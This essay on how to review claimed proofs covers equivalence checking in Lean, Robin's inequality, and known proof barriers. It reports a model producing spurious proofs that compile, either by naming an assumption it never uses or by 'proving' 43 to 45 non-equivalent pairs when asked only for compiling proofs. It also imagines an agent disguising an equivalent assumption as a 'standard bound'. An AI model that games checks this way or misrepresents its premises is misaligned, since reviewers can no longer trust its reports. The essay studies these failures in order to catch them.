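Complexity theorists have the same difficulty with computational problems. One problem reduces to another if every question of the first kind can be translated into a question of the second kind with the same answer. If the translation has no time limit, it can solve the original question and then output a fixed question known to have the same answer. Every solvable problem would then reduce to every other, except those whose answer is always yes or always no.

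The theory of NP-completeness avoids this by requiring the translation to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. For example, the question might be whether three colours suffice to colour a network with 100 points and 300 links. The translation introduces three statements for each point, saying that it is red, green or blue. It then adds 100 conditions requiring each point to have at least one colour, and 900 forbidding the two ends of any link to share one. These 1,000 conditions can all be true together exactly when three colours suffice. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to colour the points, but a program can write out the conditions almost instantly because it never looks for a colouring. A fast method for testing such sets of conditions would therefore give a fast method for colouring. A longer translation turns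 such sets of conditions into colouring questions.

The translation must be limited to fewer resources than solving the problems would take. For problems solvable in polynomial time, a polynomial-time translation can again include computing the answer, which makes the equivalences trivial. Theorists who compare those problems use stricter limits, such as a cap on memory.

The length of the equivalence proof can play the role of running time for a single open conjecture, which has no running time of its own. Suppose two conjectures have each resisted experts for a century, and a two-page proof shows that each implies the other. Those two pages almost certainly don't contain a separate proof of either conjecture, so they must show a real connection. The length has to include the proofs of any unfamiliar results cited, since an author can shorten any proof by citing enough results.

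### A limit on outside facts

Li and colleagues designed their method for a related problem, which is that Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches the theorem it is meant to translate. If a trusted formal version of the theorem exists, a program can compare the translation with it. But a test that only required a proof of each statement from the other would accept any true translation, even one that doesn't match the theorem.

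An earlier program, BEq+, restricts how the prover may search and in some cases checks that the proof mentions the other statement by name. This isn't enough, because a proof can mention a statement without using it. Li and colleagues found such a case in a pair of statements about the centre of a group, which is the set of elements that commute with all the others. The first was that the centre of a product of two groups has the same structure as the product of their centres, and the second was that the two are equal as sets. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "derived" the second from the first in two lines. The first line gave the assumed statement a name, and the second proved the goal with a library theorem. The name never appeared again, so deleting the first line would not break the proof.

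SemantEq instead fixes the permitted steps before any search begins. A step may rearrange a statement's logic, rewrite part of it using an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library, change its variables, or weaken it, for instance by dropping one of two claims joined by "and". Two statements match if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second and another leads back. In one example, the task in a competition problem is to prove that the average of ninety terms equals a certain value. One version divides the whole sum by 90, and the other divides each term by 90. Two library equations about division turn one version into the other without requiring a proof of the problem itself.

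Separate proofs fail because they don't use the starting statement. To check for this, the search program withholds that statement and tries to prove each part of the goal that the statement doesn't already assert. If it can prove any of these parts, it rejects the pair. So it rejects the pair "√2 is irrational" and "√2 is irrational and 2 + 2 = 4", even though each implies the other. Other checks reject proofs that rely on contradictory premises or that still work when the program replays them without the starting statement.

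Li and colleagues judged 369 of 1,303 pairs of formal statements to be equivalent. SemantEq's search accepted 242 of those pairs and none of the rest, while BEq+ accepted 228 of them and ten of the rest. On a separate set of 100 non-equivalent pairs, chosen and constructed to test the checks, the search accepted none and BEq+ accepted 54. With its four checks switched off, the search accepted 35. Giving it about nine times as much computing time added at most three correct matches, because many of the pairs it missed need a new object or connecting theorem, which the search isn't allowed to supply.

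Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs and used a second program to audit them. When the instructions asked only for proofs that compile, the model "proved" both directions for 43 to 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs, depending on the wording. The audit accepted none of these pairs. With the best instructions, the audit accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 266 for the search.

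The lack of false acceptances on the 104 pairs is weaker evidence than it looks. The benchmark originally labelled 102 of them equivalent, but Li and colleagues changed those labels after a review. They reviewed 88 of these pairs because their own programs had failed to match them. A person made every final decision, but pairs selected this way probably included few that the audit would accept. Under the original labels, the search still made no false acceptances and found slightly more matches than BEq+.

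They report one false acceptance by the search, on a part of the benchmark they did not score. The pair comes from an exercise in Munkres's topology textbook. The candidate translation adds an ordering of the points of a space, which its conclusion never uses. To derive the reference statement from the candidate, the search had to supply an ordering, and it used one that can be defined on any topological space. The reference contains no such ordering, so the rules should have excluded this step. The later audit checks where such objects come from and rejects the same proof.

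SemantEq is too strict to be a general test of strength because it is meant to recognise two wordings of one claim. Its results also depend on the library. If Mathlib contained a theorem that a famous conjecture is true if and only if some inequality holds, SemantEq would allow rewriting with that theorem and would match the conjecture to the inequality. Two of its ideas are still useful in reviewing. When the audit accepts only one direction, that direction indicates which statement is at least as strong. A reviewer can also apply the removal test to a claimed equivalence, by crossing out the assumed statement and checking how much of the proof still holds.

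### Robin's inequality

The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent form that needs only arithmetic and logarithms. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the hypothesis holds exactly when

σ(n) < e^γ n log log n for every whole number n > 5040.

In *Analogues of the Robin-Lagarias Criteria for the Riemann Hypothesis* (Washington and Yang, 2020), σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, the limit of 1 + ½ + … + 1/n − log n as n grows. All logarithms are natural. The value of γ is about 0.5772, so e^γ is about 1.7811.

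Since 5040 = 2⁴ × 3² × 5 × 7, its divisors add up to (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) × (1 + 3 + 9) × (1 + 5) × (1 + 7) = 31 × 13 × 6 × 8 = 19,344. The logarithm of 5040 is about 8.5252, and the logarithm of that is about 2.1430, so the bound is about 1.7811 × 5040 × 2.1430. Doubling n to 10,080 adds another factor of 2, which changes the 31 to 63.

| n | σ(n) | e^γ n log log n | Does the inequality hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
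| 5,040 | 19,344 | about 19,237 | No |
| 10,080 | 39,312 | about 39,877.5 | Yes |

Robin's theorem is a real connection between the two statements. It shows that the bound holds if the hypothesis is true and that infinitely many n break it if the hypothesis is false. Lagarias (2002), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, uses both halves to derive another equivalent, σ(n) ≤ H + e^H log H for every n ≥ 1, where H is 1 + ½ + … + 1/n. If the hypothesis is true, the new bound holds for every n above 5040 because it is larger than Robin's, and a computer check covers the smaller cases. If the hypothesis is false, Robin's exceptions exceed his bound by enough to break the new one too.

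Suppose that in early 2026 an agent had written, "By the standard bound on divisor sums (Robin, 1984), σ(n) < e^γ n log log n for n > 5040," and had used this to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The paper is real and contains the inequality. A hurried reviewer might well accept the citation, especially as Robin also proved a slightly weaker bound, with an extra term, that needs no assumption. But Robin proved only that the inequality the agent cited is equivalent to the hypothesis, so the agent would have proved nothing new about the hypothesis.

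Small changes to such an assumption can greatly change its strength. Robin's inequality has been proven for every odd number above 9. Washington and Yang halve its constant, e^γ, and show that the resulting inequality, for all sufficiently large odd numbers, is again equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. An agent that asked only for "a bound of Robin's type for odd numbers" could therefore be asking for a known theorem or for the whole hypothesis, depending on whether the constant is e^γ or half of it.

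An assumption's strength depends just as much on its quantifiers. *Reciprocal LCM powers and Robin's criterion* (2026) studies a family of quantities, one for each number κ above 1, which increase towards σ(n)/n as κ grows. The Riemann hypothesis implies Robin's bound for every member of the family. Proving the bound for a single κ does not prove the hypothesis, because that quantity stays below σ(n)/n and could obey the bound even where σ(n)/n breaks it. Proving it for a set of κ with no upper limit is enough, because wherever σ(n)/n breaks the bound, some quantity in the set is close enough to σ(n)/n to break it too. A reviewer therefore has to test the converse for the exact version the argument uses.

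There was also independent evidence for Robin's inequality. According to *CA2 numbers and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Morrill and Platt extended the verified range to 10^(10¹³), a number with ten trillion digits. They only had to test the colossally abundant numbers, a sparse set with unusually large divisor sums. Although the range is very large, the bound depends on log log n, which reaches only about 31 within it. The calculations gave good reason to believe the inequality but left infinitely many cases open.

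Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 also proved Robin's inequality, because Robin's theorem shows that the two are equivalent. A theorem in *Reciprocal LCM powers and Robin's criterion*, from October, begins "Assume the Riemann hypothesis" and now holds without that condition. *A Threshold-Crossing Condition for the Least Colossally Abundant Counterexample to Robin's Inequality* (2026) studies a number that we now know doesn't exist. For a reviewer, the strength of an assumption therefore depends on what people have proved. The verdict on a paper should carry a date, because a new proof can make an assumption weaker.

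If an agent's proof of the Riemann hypothesis starts from Robin's inequality, the argument is circular even if every premise is a theorem, unless the agent can prove the inequality without assuming the hypothesis. Robin's theorem derives the inequality from the Riemann hypothesis, so an agent that uses the theorem to justify the inequality assumes what it set out to prove.

### How a stronger assumption can help

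A stronger claim is sometimes easier to prove than a weaker one. Suppose we want to show that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. Induction on this claim fails, because knowing that one sum is a square doesn't tell us whether adding the next odd number gives another square. Induction does work on the stronger claim that the sum is n², because the next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². The original claim follows immediately, since n² is a perfect square.

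Fermat's Last Theorem is the great example of a difficult assumption that paid off. It says that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ has no solution in positive whole numbers when p is greater than 2. Mathematicians had long since reduced the problem to prime exponents of 5 or more. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey proposed attaching to any such solution the elliptic curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

The modularity conjecture (called the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture in the first section) is the claim that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Frey expected that his curve would not correspond to one. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out what remained to be proved, and Ribet proved it in 1986. Ribet's result implies that if Frey's curve were modular, there would also be a nonzero cusp form (a special kind of modular form) of weight 2 and level 2. A standard calculation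 shows that none exists. So if the modularity conjecture holds for Frey's curve, the curve cannot exist, and neither can the solution.

Frey's curve can be chosen to be semistable, a condition on how the curve behaves at each prime. The reduction therefore needed the conjecture only for semistable curves. Wiles proved the semistable case, with help from Richard Taylor on one step, and other mathematicians proved the full conjecture several years later.

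Ribet's reduction of Fermat's theorem to modularity was worthwhile even though the assumption appeared logically stronger than the conclusion. Modularity covered an infinite family of elliptic curves, and nobody knew how to derive it from Fermat's theorem. But the reduction was itself a hard theorem, and there was evidence for modularity independent of Fermat, since number theorists could take particular curves and find their modular forms. Most importantly, modularity gave mathematicians more tools than Fermat's equation, which offered little to work with on its own. Each elliptic curve has associated Galois representations, which record symmetries among certain of its points, and Wiles could compare these with the ones that come from modular forms. Ribet was also honest about what he had proved, claiming only that modularity implied Fermat's theorem.

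The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a similar structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, locates the difficulty in one estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over primes across long stretches of numbers. A further argument shows that the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean kernel has checked this argument separately, with the estimate as an explicit assumption. The converse also seems to hold, at least in the basic case, because the guide plots the band to which the Riemann hypothesis confines the prime sum, and the upper bound in the estimate eventually rises well above that band. So the estimate is probably about as strong as the conclusion. That isn't a flaw here, because Alpöge and Claude proved the estimate, using theta lifts and Galois representations that apply to it but not in any obvious way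 to the zeros.

A written guide to the same proof shows how to disclose such unproved assumptions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a 265-page working draft that derives the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis from a main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses. The draft proves none of the thirteen outright. Rubinstein says so on the page that introduces the draft, and a section of the draft lists what remains to be written up. If an agent had scattered the same thirteen statements through the text as "standard facts", a reviewer might have needed weeks to find them.

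### Questions for the reviewer

With the key assumption written out in full, a reviewer can ask four questions:

1. **Does the assumption yield the conclusion in a few lines?** If so, nearly all the difficulty is in the assumption. If the derivation is long and contains a hard theorem, the reduction may be a contribution in its own right.
2. **Does the converse hold?** A short derivation of the assumption from the conclusion, one that really uses the conclusion, settles that the two are equivalent. Failure to find one settles nothing.
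3. **Is there evidence for the assumption that doesn't come from belief in the conclusion?** Calculations and proved special cases count. So do failed attempts to refute it, though for less.
4. **Does the new form open up methods that the old one lacked?** The author should be able to name a method and show at least one case where it makes progress.

Here is how four reductions fare. The entries for evidence and methods are rough judgements.

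| Reduction | A few lines? | Converse? | Independent evidence | New methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fast three-colouring method, so P ≠ NP | Yes | Yes | Failed searches for a fast method | None |
| Robin's inequality, so the Riemann hypothesis (before November 2026) | Yes, given Robin's theorem | Yes | Calculations up to 10^(10¹³) | Computation, but no route to a proof |
| Modularity of semistable curves, so Fermat's Last Theorem (in 1986) | No | Not known | Many individual curves | Galois representations |
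| Exponential time hypothesis, so P ≠ NP (before October 2026) | Yes | Not known | Failed searches for faster algorithms | None |

The last row is a warning about the third question. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed to solve a standard NP-complete problem, a version of deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true together, must grow exponentially. Many complexity theorists relied on the hypothesis, and many conditional results assume it. Nikolaou lists a Lean-verified disproof by OpenAI among the events of October 2026. An agent that had derived P ≠ NP from the hypothesis a month earlier would have written a valid argument from a respectable assumption that was false.

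## Testing an argument against known proof barriers

A reviewer can detect a hidden assumption or a mistake in an argument before knowing where it is. The reviewer moves the argument to a setting where its conclusion is false and checks whether all the steps still seem to work. If they all do, the argument proves too much, and at least one step is wrong or depends on an unstated fact about the original setting.

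The usual proof that √2 is irrational starts by supposing that √2 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so 2 divides a², and therefore 2 divides a. Writing a = 2c gives b² = 2c², so 2 divides b too, which contradicts the fraction being in lowest terms. The same argument appears to prove that √4 is irrational, although √4 is 2. If √4 = a/b in lowest terms, then a² = 4b², so 4 divides a², and therefore 4 divides a. Writing a = 4c gives b² = 4c², so 4 divides b too. The faulty step is "therefore 4 divides a", since 4 divides 2² but not 2. The matching step for √2 is true because 2 is prime. The original proof is sound, but it leaves that premise unstated, and substituting 4 for 2 shows where the proof uses it.

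Building a suitable setting for a hard problem can be a research project. A proof barrier saves the reviewer that work because someone has already built the setting and proved that a whole class of methods works there unchanged. The reviewer only has to check whether the argument uses any method outside that class.

### Relativization

In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay published the best-known barrier to settling P versus NP. It uses oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer any question of one fixed kind in a single step. For an oracle A, P^A is the class of problems that a program can solve efficiently if it can consult A, and NP^A is the class for which it can efficiently check a proposed solution with A's help. An argument relativizes if it remains valid when every program in it gets access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Arguments that rely only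 on running programs and comparing their answers relativize, because they don't depend on how a program reaches its answer.

Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle that makes the two classes equal and another that separates them.

For the first result, let A be an oracle that decides who wins a two-player game whose rules are given by a logical formula. Any problem that a program can solve in polynomial memory, however long it takes, translates efficiently into such a game. This includes every problem in NP^A, because a program without the oracle can try the possible solutions one at a time, reusing the same memory, and work out A's answers for itself. An efficient program with access to A can therefore solve any problem in NP^A by translating it into a single question for A, so P^A = NP^A.

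For the separation, let B answer whether a given string of 0s and 1s is in a secret set. The problem is to decide whether the set contains any string of length n. If it does, one question about the right string confirms it, so the problem belongs to NP^B. Without a hint, a program has to search. For n = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings, and a program that runs for n³ steps can ask about at most a million of them. Baker, Gill and Solovay construct the set to defeat each efficient program in turn. For each program they pick a new length, longer than any string considered so far and long enough that the program can't ask about every string of that length. They run the program and answer "no" to each question about strings of that length. If the program concludes that the set has no string of that length, they add one that it didn't ask about. If it concludes that there is one, they add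 nothing. Either way the program is wrong, so P^B ≠ NP^B.

There is an oracle A for which P^A = NP^A, and an oracle B for which P^B ≠ NP^B. A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that P^A ≠ NP^A, which is false. A relativizing proof that P = NP would also prove that P^B = NP^B, which is false too. So a reviewer of a claimed proof of P ≠ NP should ask which step fails when every program can consult A.

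Suppose an agent argues as follows:

1. List all the efficient programs, and let D be the problem whose answer on the i-th input is the opposite of the i-th program's answer.
2. No efficient program solves D, because each one gets at least one input wrong.
3. D belongs to NP, because a full record of the i-th program's run would confirm the answer, and such a record is easy to check.
4. So P and NP differ.

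The same argument applies when every program has access to A, because the record then includes A's answers and the checker can confirm them by querying A again. The argument would therefore prove that P^A ≠ NP^A, which is false, so it contains a mistake. The mistake is in step 3. Each program on the list runs in polynomial time, but no single polynomial bounds them all, and the fiftieth might take n⁵⁰ steps. The records outgrow any fixed power of the input's length, so D need not belong to NP.

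Asking the same question about the earlier three-colouring argument identifies its key assumption. With A's help, an efficient program can colour networks, so the premise that no efficient colouring algorithm exists becomes false, while the inferences remain valid. The premise is therefore the only part of the argument that relativizing methods can't establish.

Some proof steps don't relativize. For example, the proof that three-colouring is NP-complete relies on describing an ordinary program's run by many small conditions, each specifying how one bit of memory changes from one step to the next. No such conditions describe the inside of an arbitrary oracle. An agent can claim that its argument avoids relativization without showing it, so the reviewer should ask for the number of the step that doesn't relativize and an explanation of why it fails when an oracle is added.

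### Natural proofs

Since the 1980s, many attempts to resolve P versus NP have used circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. As *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) explains, any program that runs for T steps has equivalent circuits with roughly T log T gates. So if some problem in NP needs enormous circuits, no efficient program can solve it.

*Natural Proofs*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, describes the usual shape of such a proof. The author finds a general property that the hard function has, then shows that no function with small circuits has it. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified what most of these properties had in common in the 1990s. Write a function of n yes-or-no inputs as a truth table, which has 2ⁿ entries. A property gives a natural proof if it meets three conditions:

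- **Constructivity.** A program can test whether a function has the property in time polynomial in the size of its truth table.
- **Largeness.** A random function has the property with a probability that isn't too small, at least one over some fixed power of 2ⁿ.
- **Usefulness.** No function with small circuits has the property.

For example, an early proof showed that small circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot compute whether the number of 1s among their inputs is odd. The proof uses the property that a function never becomes constant when most of its inputs are fixed. This property is constructive because each input can be 0, 1 or free, which gives 3ⁿ cases to test, about the 1.58th power of 2ⁿ. It is large because a random function almost never becomes constant while many inputs are free. It is useful against these circuits because each such circuit does become constant under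 a suitable choice of fixed inputs. The odd-or-even function has the property because it never becomes constant while any input is free.

Razborov and Rudich used pseudorandom functions from cryptography to show that this plan probably can't work against general circuits. A pseudorandom function depends on a secret key, and small circuits can compute it, but no attacker with limited time can distinguish it from a truly random function. *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime* (2026) defines a strong version that resists every attacker running for at most 2^(k^ε) steps, where k is a measure of security such as the key length and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Such functions exist if suitably strong one-way functions do.

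A natural property useful against all small circuits would break pseudorandom functions. The attacker writes out the function's truth table on n inputs and tests it for the property. A random function has the property noticeably often, but a pseudorandom one never does, because its circuits are small. The test takes about 2^(cn) steps for some constant c. A strong pseudorandom function with a k-bit key should resist attacks of 2^(k^ε) steps for some ε > 0. If ε is ½ and the key has n³ bits, that is 2^(n^1.5) steps, far more than the test takes once n is large. So if strong pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs large general circuits.

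A reviewer should ask the author what the property is, and then whether a random function has it and whether a program could test for it. If both answers are yes, the proof would also break much of cryptography, so an error is much more likely. Getting a clear statement of the property may take most of the effort. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) notes that the property can be difficult to separate from the proof that a particular function has it.

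### Algebrization

Around 1990, complexity theorists found important proofs that don't relativize. These proofs turn a logical formula into a polynomial, with "x and y" becoming xy, "not x" becoming 1 − x, and "x or y" becoming x + y − xy. The polynomial agrees with the formula when every variable is 0 or 1, but one can also evaluate it at other numbers, and this gives extra information. For instance, "2 or 3" is meaningless as logic, while the polynomial's value there is 2 + 3 − 6 = −1. (The actual proofs do this arithmetic in a finite number system.)

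In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the oracle test to cover this trick. They pair an oracle A with an extension of A, a low-degree polynomial that gives A's answers on 0s and 1s and also has values elsewhere. An argument for P ≠ NP algebrizes if it would still show that some problem in NP lies outside P when the NP programs can consult the extension and the P programs can consult only A. Aaronson and Wigderson found an oracle and an extension for which no such problem exists, and another pair that blocks algebrizing proofs of P = NP. Adding the polynomial trick to relativizing methods is therefore not enough to settle P versus NP. The reviewer asks the same question as before, but lets the programs on one side consult the polynomial.

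### Blum's proof and Tardos's function

A single function can refute a proof. In August 2017 Norbert Blum, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn, posted a proof that P ≠ NP. It concerned the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. In 1985 Razborov had proved that circuits without NOT gates need a very large number of gates to solve this problem. Blum claimed that the same kind of method also gives a lower bound for circuits with NOT gates, which would imply P ≠ NP because the clique problem is NP-complete.

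The lower bound for circuits without NOT gates uses only two kinds of network. In the first, k points are all linked to each other and there are no other links, so the answer is yes. In the second, the points are split into k − 1 groups, and two points are linked only if they are in different groups, as all such pairs are. The answer is no, because any k points include two from the same group, which are not linked. The bound therefore applies to any function that gives these answers and never changes from yes to no when a link is added.

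Éva Tardos had described another function of this sort in 1988. It is based on a quantity defined by László Lovász that always lies between the size of the largest fully linked set and the number of colours the network needs. For a ring of five points, the largest fully linked set has 2 points, colouring takes 3 colours, and Lovász's quantity is √5, or about 2.24. On Razborov's networks, these two bounds are both k in the "yes" networks and both k − 1 in the "no" networks, so checking whether Lovász's quantity reaches k gives the right answers.

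An efficient program can calculate Lovász's quantity to any accuracy, so Tardos's function has small circuits when NOT gates are allowed. Blum's method would have applied to this function as well as to the clique problem, and would have falsely proved that the function needs enormous circuits. Readers raised this objection within days, and Blum withdrew the paper the same month, accepting that the proof was wrong.

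The objection did not depend on finding the wrong step, but it narrowed the search. The argument without NOT gates is correct for both functions, so the error had to be in the part that deals with NOT gates. Critics of Vinay Deolalikar's claimed 2010 proof of P ≠ NP, covered in the next section, also asked whether it would apply to easy problems.

### The parity problem in sieve theory

Number theory has a barrier too. A sieve is a method for finding primes by elimination. It starts with a set of whole numbers and uses only estimates of how many are multiples of 2, of 3, of 5, of 6 and so on. In the 1940s Atle Selberg showed why these estimates aren't enough to prove that the set contains a prime.

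The whole numbers up to any limit can be divided into two groups by whether they have an even or odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so it is in the odd group. Up to 100, 49 numbers are in the even group (including 1, which has no prime factors) and 51 are in the odd group. Among the multiples of 2, 28 are even and 22 are odd by this count. As the limit grows, the split approaches half and half for all the numbers and for the multiples of any fixed number. A sieve argument that uses only these estimates therefore can't distinguish the two groups. Every prime is in the odd group because it has exactly one prime factor, but an argument that proved there were primes in that group would also prove there were primes in the even group, which has none.

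The parity problem is a useful check on a claimed proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. Chen Jingrun came very close with sieve methods in 1973, when he proved that for infinitely many primes p, the number p + 2 is either prime or a product of two primes. The parity problem explains why he could not rule out the second possibility with the sieve alone. If an agent claims to have ruled it out, the reviewer should look for the step that uses something other than counts of multiples.

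A sieve argument can overcome the parity barrier with additional input. In 1998 John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec proved that infinitely many primes have the form a² + b⁴, such as 17 = 1² + 2⁴. They supplemented the sieve with an estimate that distinguishes numbers with an even number of prime factors from those with an odd number, and much of their work went into proving that estimate.

### Tao's averaged Navier–Stokes equation

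The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its velocity can become infinite in finite time, which is called blowup. A natural way to try to rule out blowup is to use energy. The term that describes how the fluid carries its own velocity along neither creates nor destroys energy. For a smooth flow with no outside force, the kinetic energy at any time plus the energy lost to friction so far equals the kinetic energy at the start.

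In a 2016 paper, Terence Tao replaced the nonlinear term in the Navier–Stokes equations with a carefully chosen average of rotated, rescaled and otherwise modified versions of it. The new equation keeps the energy identity and many of the standard upper bounds on the original term, but Tao proved that it has smooth solutions that blow up. A proof that Navier–Stokes solutions stay smooth cannot be correct if it uses only those features, because it would also apply to Tao's equation. A reviewer should therefore ask which step uses a feature of the Navier–Stokes equations that Tao's equation lacks.

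In *The Positive Defect Problem*, Petrillo and Glimm (2026) use Tao's equation to assess their own attempt to show that blowup does happen. They look for a quantity that must stay above a fixed floor for as long as the flow remains smooth, but also below a ceiling that falls over time. If the floor is 1 and the ceiling is 100/t², the flow can remain smooth only until t = 10. The difficulty is finding a quantity that obeys both bounds.

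One candidate is the rate at which the flow loses energy beyond what friction removes. Petrillo and Glimm point out that this rate is zero wherever the flow is smooth, so assuming a positive lower bound on it amounts to assuming the blowup that the argument is meant to prove. They restate the assumption in terms of energy moving to ever finer scales, and prove that one version is equivalent to a positive energy loss of this kind, which they call a defect. A defect implies blowup, but nobody knows whether blowup implies a defect, and Tao's equation blows up without one. Petrillo and Glimm conclude that their argument depends on a statement at least as strong as the problem itself. Few authors check their own work this way, and a reviewer would want a research agent to do so.

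On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a blowup for the actual Navier–Stokes equations. According to Nikolaou, about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, and a Lean formalisation took another 17 hours. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* states that for any positive viscosity, a fluid that starts at rest under a suitable smooth force can reach unbounded velocity in finite time while its kinetic energy stays bounded. The proof starts from a chosen flow and defines the force as whatever is left over when that flow is substituted into the equations. Most of the proof is devoted to making that remainder smooth.

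This doesn't conflict with Tao's barrier, which limits proofs that flows stay smooth but not proofs of blowup. In related work, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had constructed blowups for several simpler fluid equations, and Forkast reported that Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to extending that work to the full Navier–Stokes equations.

The problem without a force was still open when Petrillo and Glimm wrote in late September, so reviewers will still see claimed proofs that unforced flows stay smooth. They can now test these proofs against OpenAI's theorem as well as Tao's equation. Tao's equation changes how the fluid carries its own velocity without adding a force, whereas OpenAI's theorem concerns the original equation with a smooth force added. Many energy estimates still hold with such a force because it adds only a bounded amount of energy. If a proof of smoothness would also work with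 a smooth force added, it contradicts OpenAI's theorem. A correct proof must fail in both settings, and its author should be able to identify the step that fails in each.

### How a correct proof gets past a barrier

A barrier rules out methods of proof but does not settle whether the conclusion is true. For example, the oracles A and B together rule out relativizing proofs of either answer to P versus NP. An argument can get past every known barrier and still be wrong because of an ordinary error.

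A barrier may also rule out fewer proofs than it appears to. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* points out that a natural proof might establish some statement A, and an argument that isn't natural might then derive a strong lower bound from A. The natural proofs barrier doesn't exclude this, so a reviewer shouldn't reject a proof just because one part is natural. The paper also says it is unclear what relativization implies for circuits with few layers.

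The 2026 Navier–Stokes construction is a good example of how a proof can answer a known barrier. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, a readable account of part of OpenAI's proof, Lei and Ren (2026) recall earlier theorems that rule out unforced blowup in which the flow keeps exactly the same shape as it shrinks. OpenAI's flow is only approximately of this kind, because its core shrinks faster in width than in height, and it also has a force. These differences let a reader see why the earlier theorems don't apply.

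Many correct proofs don't explain how they avoid known barriers. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean formalisation, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain systems of equations. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Moshkovitz's first reaction was to complain that the paper cites previous work "without discussing why it can be used despite impossibility results". The proof was nevertheless correct, and by the end of the month Moshkovitz had studied it with several colleagues and could explain its main idea, a new way of encoding information. An author's silence about a barrier is therefore worth questioning, but it is a poor reason to reject a formally checked proof.

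If an argument hasn't been formally checked, its silence about known barriers should count more heavily against it, especially on P versus NP. In September, a reader commenting on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, asked why a proof might not just combine known ideas in a long enough sequence. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who writes for the blog, replied that it would have to be surprising "because the usual tools won't work". OpenAI's October release offers modest support for this view. Aaronson notes that the company tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly a tenth of them, but P ≠ NP was not among the results, "surely not for lack of trying". The support is only modest because each problem got about three hours and most of the other problems went unsolved too.

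### Barriers that rest on unproved assumptions

Relativization, algebrization and Tao's result are unconditional theorems. The natural proofs barrier depends on strong pseudorandom functions, and nobody has proved that they exist. If they don't, natural proofs against general circuits may be possible. Reviewers have had more reason to worry about this since October 2026. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* recounts how several standard conjectures about the difficulty of computational problems, including the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), were refuted within a few weeks that month.

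The disproof of ETH leaves the natural proofs barrier standing. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms, from OpenAI and Anthropic, as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

for a problem with n variables. ETH said that the exponent had to be at least some fixed fraction of n. The new exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction, but extremely slowly. At n = 2^10,000, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is still about 13% of n. For comparison, n^0.99 at that size is n divided by 2^100.

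The barrier needs much less than ETH, only pseudorandom functions that resist attacks of 2^(k^ε) steps for some ε, which could be ½ or 0.01. To attack such a function with the new algorithm, one would write "this key produces these outputs" as logical conditions, with at least one variable for each of the k key bits and usually many more for the gates of the circuit. Even with only k variables, the attack's exponent would eventually exceed k^0.99. Refuting the assumption this way would require a far faster algorithm, with an exponent that grows more slowly than every fixed power of n.

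Brunner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about other results that relied on ETH. Many still hold, with slightly weaker bounds, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm brings the exponent down to n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε above 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it, and they are also useless in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type gains anything on general problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

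The assumption could still fail in other ways. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler disproof only a month after the originals, so these methods may produce further results. Aaronson has also heard that AI companies have quietly begun testing whether their latest internal models can break important cryptographic methods. The barrier holds if even one family of strong pseudorandom functions exists, so breaking one cipher wouldn't remove it, but a general attack on all such families would. For now, "this proof is natural" remains a serious objection to a claimed proof of P ≠ NP, but the reviewer should record the objection together with the assumption behind it.

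### When no barrier is known

Most research questions have no published barrier, so the reviewer has to build the test. The reviewer lists the facts about the original setting that the proof uses, then looks for another setting, as small as possible, where those facts hold and the conclusion is false. Running the argument there shows which step fails. Geometers did this for attempts to prove Euclid's parallel postulate when they found geometries in which his other axioms hold and the postulate is false.

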